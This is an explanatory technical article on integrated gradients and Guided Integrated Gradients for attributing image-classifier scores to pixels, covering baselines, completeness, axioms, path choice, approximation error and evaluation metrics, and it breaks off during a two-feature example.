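# Guided Integrated Gradients and baseline choice in explaining image classifiers

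## Classifier scores, gradients and what an attribution measures

Guided Integrated Gradients (Guided IG) explains why an image classifier gave a picture a particular score. Like other feature attribution methods, it divides the score among the picture's pixels to show which parts raised it and which lowered it. It modifies integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Both methods measure the score against a reference image, the baseline, which is often plain black, and add up the classifier's response over a series of images leading from the baseline to the picture. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) changed the series of images because the original one often scattered attribution over regions unrelated to the predicted class.

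Sundararajan and colleagues had practical uses in mind, such as helping a developer debug a network or showing a doctor which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. These uses require the explanation to describe the classifier accurately, which is difficult to check.

### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called input features, and returns a list of scores, one per class. Each pixel has one input feature per colour channel, so a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 features. Classifiers for ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, have 1,000 classes.

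The raw score for a class is its logit. Logits can take any value, positive or negative, and a final step named softmax turns them into probabilities that sum to 1. If y_i is the logit of class i, its probability is

p_i = exp(y_i) / [exp(y_1) + exp(y_2) + … + exp(y_C)]

where C is the number of classes. Suppose a classifier has three classes and gives a picture the logits 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for car. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Now suppose that someone paints over a dog in the background, and that the dog logit falls to 0 while the cat logit stays at 2. The probability of cat rises to 0.79, although nothing about the cat has changed.

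This coupling matters for explanations. Kapishnikov, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2019) point out in *XRAI* that the pixels of a dog can affect the softmax output for "cat" simply because the dog competes for probability. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*, use the logit in their evaluations to avoid this problem. Practice is divided, though, and *Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient-based methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), allows either number to be explained.

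Whichever number the user picks, it belongs to one class, called the target class. This is usually the predicted class, but it can be the true class or any other. The same picture therefore has one possible explanation for each class.

### What an attribution claims

An attribution is the signed share of a change in the output that a method credits to one input feature. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with a picture of a cat and a dog, where the target class is "cat". Adding the cat to an empty image raises the output from near 0 to 1.0. Adding the dog then lowers it to 0.6, so the dog's pixels together receive −0.4, and a background that changes nothing receives about zero. The attributions satisfy completeness, meaning that they sum to the output for the full picture minus the output for the empty one, which here is 0.6.

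An attribution map displays the values for all pixels as an image, which can lose information. For example, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) adds up the attributions of a pixel's colour channels and plots the absolute value, so a pixel that lowered the score looks the same as one that raised it.

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the way people assign blame, which is to compare an outcome with what would have happened if the supposed cause had been absent. Every pixel always has some value, so a classifier has no built-in way to represent an absent one. The user has to choose an image to represent absence, such as the empty image in the cat example, and this image is called the baseline.

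Integrated gradients can give different attributions for the same function and input when the baseline changes. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with f(x1, x2) = x1 · x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), each feature receives 1/2. With the baseline (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so it receives 0 and the second receives 1. Both attributions are correct for the baselines used.

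For the same function with the baseline (0, 0), each feature has an attribution of 1/2, but setting either one back to 0 lowers the output by the full 1, because the product becomes 0. Attributions divide the total change in output among the features, so a pixel's attribution should not be read as a forecast of what removing that pixel alone would do.

### Why the gradient at the input fails

The most obvious way to find which pixels matter is to measure how the score responds to a small change in each one. The gradient lists these responses as slopes, one per input feature, and one backward pass through the network computes them all. For a linear function such as f = 3·x1 − 2·x2, the gradient is (3, −2) everywhere, and multiplying each slope by its feature's value divides the output sensibly among the features. Neural networks are not linear, so their slopes change from one image to the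 next, and the gradient at an image describes only how the score behaves close to that image.

Sundararajan and colleagues show the resulting failure with a function of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In this example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

| x | 1 − x | ReLU(1 − x) | f(x) | Slope of f at x |
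|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 (input) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the input. There is only one feature, so completeness requires its attribution to equal the entire rise, which is 1. The gradient at the input is 0, and multiplying it by the feature's value, 2, still gives 0.

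The example violates a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity. If the baseline and the input differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. The violation occurs because the output saturates, or flattens, near the input. The output changes only between 0 and 1, so the slope at 2 is zero.

Removing features one at a time can also fail to show their effect on the output. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a network unit whose output equals the sum of its two inputs until that sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, the slope with respect to each is 0. Removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0.

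Trained classifiers saturate too. Sturmfels and colleagues plotted the correct-class output of Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, along a straight line from the baseline to a photograph. The output climbed early, flattened quickly, and was barely changing by the full photograph. Integrated gradients therefore adds up the slopes along the whole path, including the early stretch where the score rises.

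### Faithfulness and agreement with people

Anyone can work out the right attribution for a one-line function, but there is no known right answer to check against when a trained network classifies a photograph. People tend to judge an attribution map by whether it highlights what they would have looked at themselves. *Saliency Maps* includes a picture of ramen that a network labelled "soup bowl" with a probability of 50%. One method highlighted some of the ingredients and the area around the chopsticks, while another highlighted the egg and the upper part of the bowl, and the network could have relied on either.

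Faithfulness is the degree to which an attribution reflects what the model uses. Sarpong and Commey contrast this with what a human would do given the same input, which may differ. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, imagine a classifier that labels a picture "car" partly because of the road beneath the car. A faithful map would highlight the road, which would lower its score if it were graded by how well it outlines the car.

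When a map highlights the background, the classifier may be using the background, or the attribution method may have highlighted it by mistake. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that they could think of no empirical test that distinguished faults in the model from faults in the attribution method, or either from the side effects of altering the image. They therefore turned to formal requirements such as Sensitivity. Most later work still compares methods by numerical scores, five of which recur in the literature on Guided IG.

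### Scores for comparing attribution maps

Annotation AUC measures how well an attribution agrees with human annotators, who mark the pixels of the object. It is the area under the ROC curve (AUC) when each pixel's attribution is used to predict whether the pixel lies inside the marked region. A score of 1 means that every pixel inside the region has a higher attribution than every pixel outside it, and a random ranking scores about 0.5. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) use this metric and call it AUC-ROC.

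The deletion score does not use human annotations. Petsiuk and colleagues remove pixels from the picture in order of attribution, highest first, and record the probability of the target class as they go. If the map gives the highest attributions to the pixels the classifier depends on, the probability drops early and the area under the curve is small, so lower is better. For the insertion score, they restore pixels to a blurred copy of the picture in the same order, and a larger area is better. They start from a blurred copy because the classifier might label an oval patch on a blank canvas as a balloon.

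Suppose a picture has four pixels, A to D, and the probability of the target class is 0.9 for the whole picture and 0 for a blank one. Suppose also that the insertion and deletion scores use the same blank picture. The formula in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) averages the probability over the steps. One attribution map ranks the pixels A, B, C, D, and the other ranks them in reverse.

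| Ranking | Probability after each deletion | Deletion score | Probability after each insertion | Insertion score | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.20 | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.775 | 0.575 |
| D, C, B, A | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.425 | −0.125 |

The last column is DiffID, for which higher is better. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) introduced it because half-erased pictures look unlike anything in the training data, and the classifier's reaction to this distorts both scores. Subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score is meant to cancel some of the distortion. Values vary widely with the dataset and the network. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary integrated gradients on ImageNet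 with the ResNet18 network and obtained 0.2560 for insertion and 0.0971 for deletion, giving a DiffID of 0.1589. On a dataset of cat and dog breeds, with the VGG16 network, the same method reached 0.5258.

Kim and colleagues also used DiffID to compare logits with probabilities as the quantity to explain. For their own variant of integrated gradients, switching to logits lowered DiffID in all nine combinations of dataset and network, by 0.1287 on average. This is some evidence for probabilities, but DiffID tracks the classifier's confidence, which may give maps computed from probabilities an advantage.

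The softmax information curve, from Kapishnikov and colleagues (2019), resembles insertion but measures information instead of counting pixels. It starts from a fully blurred picture and sharpens the regions with the highest attribution first. The horizontal axis is the compressed file size of the partly sharpened picture relative to that of the original, and the vertical axis is the softmax probability of the original label relative to its value on the original picture. A larger area under the curve indicates a better attribution. The curve uses file size because some pixels are more informative than others. For example, a few pixels along the outline of a cat can carry more information than the same number from a patch of fur.

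### Valid and spurious features

Even a perfectly faithful map shows only what the classifier uses, not whether it should use it. That second question is about visual properties such as a shape or a texture, which usually span many pixels and therefore many input features.

Suppose a classifier learns to recognise cows from photographs taken in pastures. The shape of the animal's head and body is a valid feature, because its link to the label "cow" should hold wherever people use the classifier. Grass is a spurious feature. It predicts the label well in the training photographs, but it could mislead the classifier when a cow is on a beach or a meadow is empty. Petsiuk and colleagues mention grass as a cue that a network may adopt although a person would not.

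If the classifier relies on the grass, a faithful attribution map should highlight it. That map would score badly on annotation AUC because the annotators marked the cow, but it could score well on deletion because removing the grass would lower the probability. A map that neatly outlined the cow would get a better annotation score but hide the classifier's reliance on grass, which is the fault the user most needs to find.

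## Computing integrated gradients

To get around saturation, integrated gradients averages the slopes of the class score over many images between the baseline and the picture. Sundararajan and colleagues define the attribution of input feature i as

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the score of the target class, x is the input and x′ is the baseline. α marks a position on the straight line between the two images. The image x′ + α(x − x′) is the baseline at α = 0 and the input at α = 1. With a black baseline, α = 0.5 gives the input at half its brightness.

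Integrating the slope ∂F/∂x_i from 0 to 1 gives its average along the line. Feature i's attribution is this average multiplied by x_i − x′_i, the feature's change from its baseline value.

A pixel that equals the baseline has a distance factor of zero, so its attribution is zero. With a black baseline, the factor is the pixel's own value. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that multiplying by pixel values can carry an edge from the picture into the attribution map even if the slopes contain no edge.

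### Why the attributions sum to the change in score

Completeness follows from two rules of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the score at position α, so that g(0) is the score of the baseline and g(1) is the score of the input. As α rises, every feature moves at once, and feature i moves at the rate x_i − x′_i. The chain rule adds up the effects of all these movements:

g′(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∂F/∂x_i

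The fundamental theorem of calculus says that integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the attributions, so

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x′)

The derivation also explains the distance factor, which is the rate of movement that the chain rule brings in.

The fundamental theorem applies only if the score is smooth enough, and ReLU networks have kinks. Sundararajan and colleagues assumed that the score is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, showed that this is not enough, using Cantor's staircase as a counterexample. This continuous function climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1.

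Their own proof assumes that the score is Lipschitz continuous, meaning it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and that its gradient exists at almost every point of the path. The second assumption can fail when the path runs along a kink. For example, max(x1, x2) has a kink wherever x1 = x2, which includes the whole straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so integrated gradients is undefined for that path.

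### A worked example

Take F(x1, x2) = x1(1 + x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The output rises from 0 to 2. The slope for x1 is 1 + x2 and the slope for x2 is x1. On the straight line both features equal α, so

IG_1 = 1 × ∫₀¹ (1 + α) dα = 1.5

IG_2 = 1 × ∫₀¹ α dα = 0.5

The attributions sum to 2, as completeness requires. The gradient at the input is (2, 1), and multiplying it by the feature values gives a sum of 3, which is more than the function's increase from the baseline to the input.

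### Approximating the integral

A trained network usually has no formula to integrate, so software averages the slopes at a limited number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues use m evenly spaced steps and take the slope at the right end of each, at α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1. The table applies this rule and two alternatives to the example. The completeness gap is the sum of the attributions minus the true change in output, which is 2.

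| Rule | Values of α | x1 | x2 | Sum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right endpoints, 4 steps | 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 | 1.625 | 0.625 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| Left endpoints, 4 steps | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 | 1.375 | 0.375 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Midpoints, 4 steps | 0.125, 0.375, 0.625, 0.875 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Right endpoints, 10 steps | 0.1, 0.2, …, 1 | 1.55 | 0.55 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The right endpoints overshoot because both slopes rise along the path, so each step is steepest at its end. The user can detect the error without knowing the exact attributions by comparing the sum of the approximate attributions with the difference between the classifier's scores for the input and the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend making this check and adding steps if the sum is too far off. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the approximation within 5%. The example reaches 5% at ten steps.

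Using more steps reduces the error. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error for the left-endpoint rule. The squared width of each step is multiplied by the rate at which the slope changes there, and the bound is half the sum of these products. With four steps in the example, this is ½ × 4 × 1 × 0.25² = 0.125 for each feature, which is exactly the error in the table. Doubling the number of steps halves it. The paper's algorithm keeps the number of steps fixed and positions them to minimize the bound.

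Changing the integration rule can reduce the error more than adding steps. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) notes that for smooth scores the error of the midpoint rule can shrink with the square of the step width, so doubling the number of steps divides the error by four. The midpoint rule needs no more gradient computations than the left-endpoint rule.

Real classifiers are often not smooth, which weakens this argument. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the rules on networks whose output is piecewise linear. The slopes of such a network are constant between kinks, so finding every kink on the path gives the exact integral. The experiment then added sample points until each approximation stayed within 5% of the exact value. The trapezoidal rule, which averages the slopes at the two ends of each step, needed 20–40% fewer samples per image on average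 than the endpoint rules. For every model tested, however, the trapezoidal rule was less accurate on some images.

The number of steps needed varies between networks. Sundararajan and colleagues needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system, which they attributed to its strong non-linearity. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) measured the completeness gap of several language models at nine step counts from 100 to 1,500. The gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral, but Qwen converged more slowly, and the main experiments used 1,000 steps for it.

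### What the completeness gap can miss

*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the size of the completeness gap equals the numerical error in the combined integral of all the slopes. A large gap therefore always means the approximation is poor, but a small gap is weaker evidence that it is good, because errors in different features can cancel.

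For F(x1, x2) = x1 + x1² − x2², again from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the exact attributions are 2 and −1, which sum to the output change of 1. Four right-endpoint steps give 2.25 and −1.25. Both are wrong by 0.25, but they also sum to 1, so the gap is zero.

Comparing individual attributions at two step counts exposes the problem. With eight steps the values become 2.125 and −1.125, so they have clearly not settled. *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling* (2026), which applies path integrals to a biological model, does a similar check by computing the attributions with 16 and then 32 sample points and adding up the absolute differences. If these exceed roughly 0.1% of the total absolute attribution, the paper continues to 64 or 128 points. It also checks the sum of the attributions.

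### The procedure for a photograph

The integrated gradients tutorial from TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, applies the method to a photograph of a fireboat. The steps below follow the tutorial and add a check of the sum.

1. Choose the target class and the baseline. The tutorial uses "fireboat" and a black image. The target class stays the same throughout, even if the classifier prefers another class for some of the darker images.
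2. Interpolate between the baseline and the picture. With 240 steps this produces 241 images, from black to full brightness.
3. Compute the gradient of the target-class score at each image.
4. Average the gradients. The tutorial uses the trapezoidal rule.
5. Multiply each feature's average slope by the difference between its input value and its baseline value.
6. Compare the sum of the attributions with the change in score. If the gap is large, add steps or change the rule and repeat from step 2.
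7. Combine the three colour channels into one number per pixel.
8. Display the result as an image, often on top of the photograph.

The score in step 3 can be a logit or a probability, but the check in step 6 must use the same quantity. The tutorial uses the probability. It rises as the image brightens, largely flattens from α = 0.6, and ends at about 40%. The map highlights the water cannons and their jets more than the boat, so a user might ask how the classifier would treat a fireboat that is not spraying water.

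Most of the computation is in step 3, which requires a backward pass through the network for every image. The tutorial's code processes the images in batches to save memory. An accurate result can take thousands of interpolation steps, according to the tutorial.

### What the display can hide

The attributions in step 5 satisfy completeness, up to numerical error, but the picture the user sees may not. Suppose a pixel's red, green and blue attributions are 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The TensorFlow tutorial adds their absolute values, which gives 0.6, so the pixel looks bright. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds the signed values first. They sum to 0, so the same pixel would be black in its maps and look unimportant.

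Smilkov and colleagues give a reason for dropping the sign when displaying gradients. A dark ball on a bright background would have a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background a positive one, although both are evidence for "ball". They found that absolute values gave clearer maps for ImageNet, but that the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white in their dataset.

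The sign of an attribution has a more definite meaning in integrated gradients, because a negative attribution marks a feature whose change from the baseline lowered the score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The edges of lesions received positive attributions and their interiors negative ones, which suggested that the network was responding to the boundaries. Taking absolute values would make both the edges and the interiors look like evidence for the diagnosis.

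Displaying every negative value can also clutter the map. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) observed that negative attributions often lie next to positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of them. Occasionally a whole object has negative attributions because it counts against the predicted class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first, and hiding the negative values only if they prove mostly redundant.

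Attributions are also hard to display as brightness because a few pixels have far larger values than the rest. In a fireboat photograph examined by Sundararajan and colleagues (2019), the 500 strongest pixels accounted for only 7.7% of the total attribution magnitude, yet a linear brightness scale showed little else. Across 63 images of about a million pixels each, it took around 150,000 pixels to account for 80% of the magnitude.

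The usual remedy is to cap attributions at the 99th percentile, so that every pixel above that value is equally bright. Sundararajan and colleagues (2019) measured the effect on the strongest pixels that together made up 75% of the positive attribution for the fireboat. Before capping, the maximum attribution was about 25 times the weakest in that group, so on a brightness scale from 0 to 255 the weakest pixel would appear at about 10, which looks black. Capping reduced the ratio to 5 and raised that pixel's brightness to about 50, which is visible.

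The cap hides differences among the top 1% of pixels. Judging by the ratios, the strongest pixel had about five times the attribution of a pixel at the cap, but the two look equally bright. Comparing the strongest pixels or checking completeness requires the original signed values.

### Other paths between the same images

The straight line is one of many routes from the baseline to the input. A path is a function γ(t) that starts at the baseline when t = 0 and arrives at the input when t = 1. A path method credits feature i with

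A_i = ∫₀¹ ∂F(γ(t))/∂x_i × γ_i′(t) dt

where γ_i′(t) is the rate at which feature i is moving at time t. On the straight line this rate is always x_i − x′_i, so it can come out of the integral, and the formula becomes that of integrated gradients. Completeness holds for other paths by the same derivation, as long as the score is smooth enough along them. Changing the path between fixed endpoints therefore leaves the total alone and only moves credit between features.

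For the function x1(1 + x2), the attributions depend on which input changes from 0 to 1 first. If x1 changes first, its slope is 1 throughout because x2 is 0, so its attribution is 1. Then x2 changes while x1 is 1, and its attribution is also 1. If x2 changes first, its slope is 0 because x1 is 0, so its attribution is 0. Then x1 changes with a slope of 2, and its attribution is 2.

| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | x1 | x2 | Sum |
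|---|---|---|---|
| x1 first, then x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Straight line | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| x2 first, then x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Multiplying out the function gives x1 + x1·x2. The term x1 involves only one feature, so it adds 1 to that feature's attribution on every path. The product x1·x2 is an interaction, meaning that the effect of each feature depends on the value of the other, and only the credit for this term changes with the path. Lerma and Lucas draw the path inside a square with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). For the product, x1's attribution is the area under the path and x2's is the area above it. The straight line cuts the square in half, so each feature gets 1/2.

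In a model without interactions, the output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single feature. The slope for a feature then depends only on that feature's value, so its attribution is the change in its own term, whichever path is used. For example, 3·x1 − 2·x2 gives attributions of 3 and −2 on every path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The choice of path matters for image classifiers, which have many interactions because a pixel usually means little without its neighbours.

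### The axioms

Because the endpoints and completeness don't determine the path, Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) used further axioms, or formal requirements, to justify the straight line. Integrated gradients satisfies Sensitivity, which the gradient at the input violates. When the baseline and the input differ in only one feature, every other feature receives zero attribution, so the one that differs receives the whole change in output.

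Implementation invariance requires two networks that compute the same function to receive the same attributions, however different their internal wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) compare two small networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The functions f and g have equal outputs for every input. At the input (3, 1) with the baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives attributions of 1.5 and −0.5 for both. DeepLIFT, which passes credit backwards through the layers, gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. Path methods give the same attributions to functions with equal outputs because they use only the slopes of the overall function.

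Three more axioms complete the list:

- **Linearity:** if a model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.
- **Dummy:** a feature that the function does not depend on receives zero.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input, they receive equal attributions.

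The two features in x1·x2 are interchangeable, so with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), symmetry requires an attribution of 1/2 for each. Integrating along the straight line gives these attributions, but integrating along a path that changes one feature before the other does not.

### The claim that the method is unique

Later work found counterexamples to two claims made by Sundararajan and colleagues (2017). The first was that path methods are the only methods that always satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that integrated gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry. If both claims had held, integrated gradients would have been the natural choice for anyone who accepted the axioms.

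The claim about path methods relied on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing a project's cost among participants. In that setting, the cost never falls when someone demands more, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, pointed out that neither condition holds for neural networks, whose scores can fall as well as rise.

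They constructed a counterexample from x1·x2, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). Their path detours through (0, 1) and (1, 1). Along the way, x1 receives 1, and x2 receives −1 as it returns to 0. The attribution, (1, −1), satisfies all four axioms in the claim, even though x2 has the same value at both ends and raising either feature never lowers the output in the unit square. On a monotone path, where no feature ever reverses direction, neither attribution could be negative. The detour method is therefore neither a monotone path method nor an average of several, the methods that Friedman's theorem describes.

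Lerma and Lucas found the flaw in the claim about symmetry. The axiom applies only when two features have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the input. They defined a path that is straight in those cases and curved in others, so the axiom does not rule it out. From (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), for example, the path passes through (0.4375, 0.1875), which is off the straight line. They called their example artificial and saw no reason to abandon straight lines "without justification".

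Both claims can be repaired with stronger assumptions. Lundstrom and colleagues added an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls while features move from their baseline values towards their input values. This requirement excludes the detour. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity are exactly the averages of monotone path methods. The result extends to ReLU networks under some technical conditions.

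In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) then used affine scale invariance to single out the straight line. This axiom requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius or from a 0 to 255 pixel scale to a 0 to 1 scale. A path method that satisfies it must use the same path for every pair of images, stretched to fit. Before stretching, the path can run from all zeros to all ones. Every feature then starts and ends at the same values, so symmetry requires them all to move together in a straight line, which stays straight when stretched to fit any other pair of images.

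They also give characterisations that do not assume a path at all.

| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Monotone path methods | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| Attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| Attribution methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity |
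| The same, for smooth functions only | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity |

Proportionality requires each feature's credit to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its attribution per unit of change in the feature is not greater either. The characterisation in the table uses a version of this axiom that also covers ReLU networks.

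For the product x1¹⁰⁰ · x2, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2, the output is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients attributes 100/101 of this output to x1 and 1/101 to x2, in proportion to how often each appears in the multiplication. Continuity extends this rule for products to other smooth functions through their polynomial approximations.

These theorems make the case for integrated gradients more precise, but a user still has to accept the extra axioms. Proportionality makes obvious sense for investors in a common fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning. They also doubt that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

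### Averaging over orders of the features

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, also satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. A feature's Shapley value is the change in output when that feature is switched from its baseline value to its input value, averaged over all possible orders of switching the features one at a time. Each order is a path along the edges of a box, so the Shapley value is an average of path methods. It does not contradict the repaired theorems, which either consider single paths or add axioms that it does not satisfy.

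Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) compare the two methods on min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line from baseline to input, x2 is three times x1, so the minimum is x1. The slope is 1 for x1 and 0 for x2, so integrated gradients attributes 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can change. If x1 changes first, the output stays at 0 because x2 is still 0, then rises to 1 when x2 changes, so x2 gets all the credit. The reverse order gives all the credit to x1, so each feature averages 1/2.

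Both answers account for the whole change. Integrated gradients credits the feature that limits the output along the line, while the Shapley value reflects that the output cannot rise until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

For images, they had practical reasons to prefer the straight line. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 pixels, which can be switched from the baseline to the photograph in 10,000 factorial different orders. Even a single order takes 10,000 evaluations of the network, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. Switching pixels one at a time also produces images that are part photograph and part baseline. They suspected that the network's response to such images could distort the attributions, because the images may be very unlike anything in the training data.

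## Why the straight path produces noise and how Guided Integrated Gradients avoids it

The straight path avoids images that are part photograph and part baseline, but its attribution maps are often noisy. In an example from Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), a classifier labels a photograph "house finch", and integrated gradients assigns attribution to the bird but also scatters it over the rest of the picture. Similarly, a map for "goldfinch" in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* highlights the green background.

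Researchers call this scattered attribution "noise", although Smilkov and colleagues warned that a network might really depend on pixels that look random to a person. Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions, so it can't be used to determine whether the network depends on those pixels.

### Steep slopes where the score is flat

By the chain rule, the slope of the score along the path is a sum over all features, where each term is the feature's slope times the rate at which the feature changes. These terms can be large and still nearly cancel, because some are positive and others negative. Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found this pattern on the path to an example photograph. From α = 0.3 onwards, the slope along the path was close to zero, but the gradient stayed large. They report that the size of the gradient exceeded the slope along the path by an order of magnitude.

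In the one-feature function that illustrated saturation, the gradient was zero wherever the output was flat. With 150,528 features, the output is flat whenever the features' terms sum to zero, even if the individual terms are not zero. Each feature still accumulates its own term, which ends up in the attribution map.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured the effect on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each straight path at the point where the logit reached 90% of its total rise, then computed attributions separately for the early part and the late part, which accounts for only the remaining 10%.

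| Network | Average α at the cut | Size of late attributions relative to early ones | Similarity of early map to full map | Similarity of late map to full map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.48 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.77 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.73 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Similarity here means cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps that differ only in overall strength. In all three networks, the late attributions were larger than the early ones and more similar to the full map.

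The late attributions were also less faithful. Miglani and colleagues removed pixels from the highest-ranked down and, separately, from the lowest-ranked up, then measured the area between the two curves of the model's output, where a larger area means a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the area was 0.284 with the early attributions, 0.249 with the full ones and 0.157 with the late ones, and the order was the same for the other two networks. Their method, Split IG, keeps only the early part of the path, so the attributions sum to 90% of the change in score.

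These figures apply to logits. If we ignore the other classes, each slope of a probability p is the logit's slope multiplied by p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so a very confident prediction can shrink the slopes late in the path.

### Why the noise does not average out

Irrelevant slopes would add little noise if they varied at random from step to step. Their average over 200 independent steps would be about 1/√200, or 7%, of their typical size. If the slopes at any two steps had a correlation of 0.25, the average would be about half their typical size, and adding steps would barely reduce it.

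Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) compared the gradients at α = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the path to the house finch photograph with those at all other steps, and concluded that gradients along the path tend to correlate. One photograph is weak evidence for this correlation, although Miglani and colleagues showed on many photographs that the late slopes do not cancel.

Whether the noise is correlated along the path matters for other remedies too. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its variant of Integrated Gradients has lower variance than the original, but the proof as it stands applies only if the noise is uncorrelated.

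Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trace the steep slopes to images close to those on the path. Very near an image on the straight line, they could find one image with a very low score for the target class and another with a very high score. The score must therefore change steeply nearby, even if it is flat along the path. In their abstract on Google's research site, they attribute the problem to "adversarial examples", the usual term for images altered very slightly in a way that makes a classifier misjudge them. A straight line takes no account of the model, so nothing keeps it away from such places.

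### A feature that should receive nothing

A function of two features reproduces the problem:

G(x1, x2) = x1 + 4·x1·x2(1 − x2)

The output rises from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (1, 1). Switching x2 between 0 and 1 does not change the output at either end. The output is 0 whenever x1 is 0, and when x1 is 1, it is 1 whether x2 is 0 or 1. Only intermediate values of x2 have an effect. For example, the output at (1, 0.5) is 2. The feature x2 behaves like a background pixel that disturbs the classifier only when it is partly faded.

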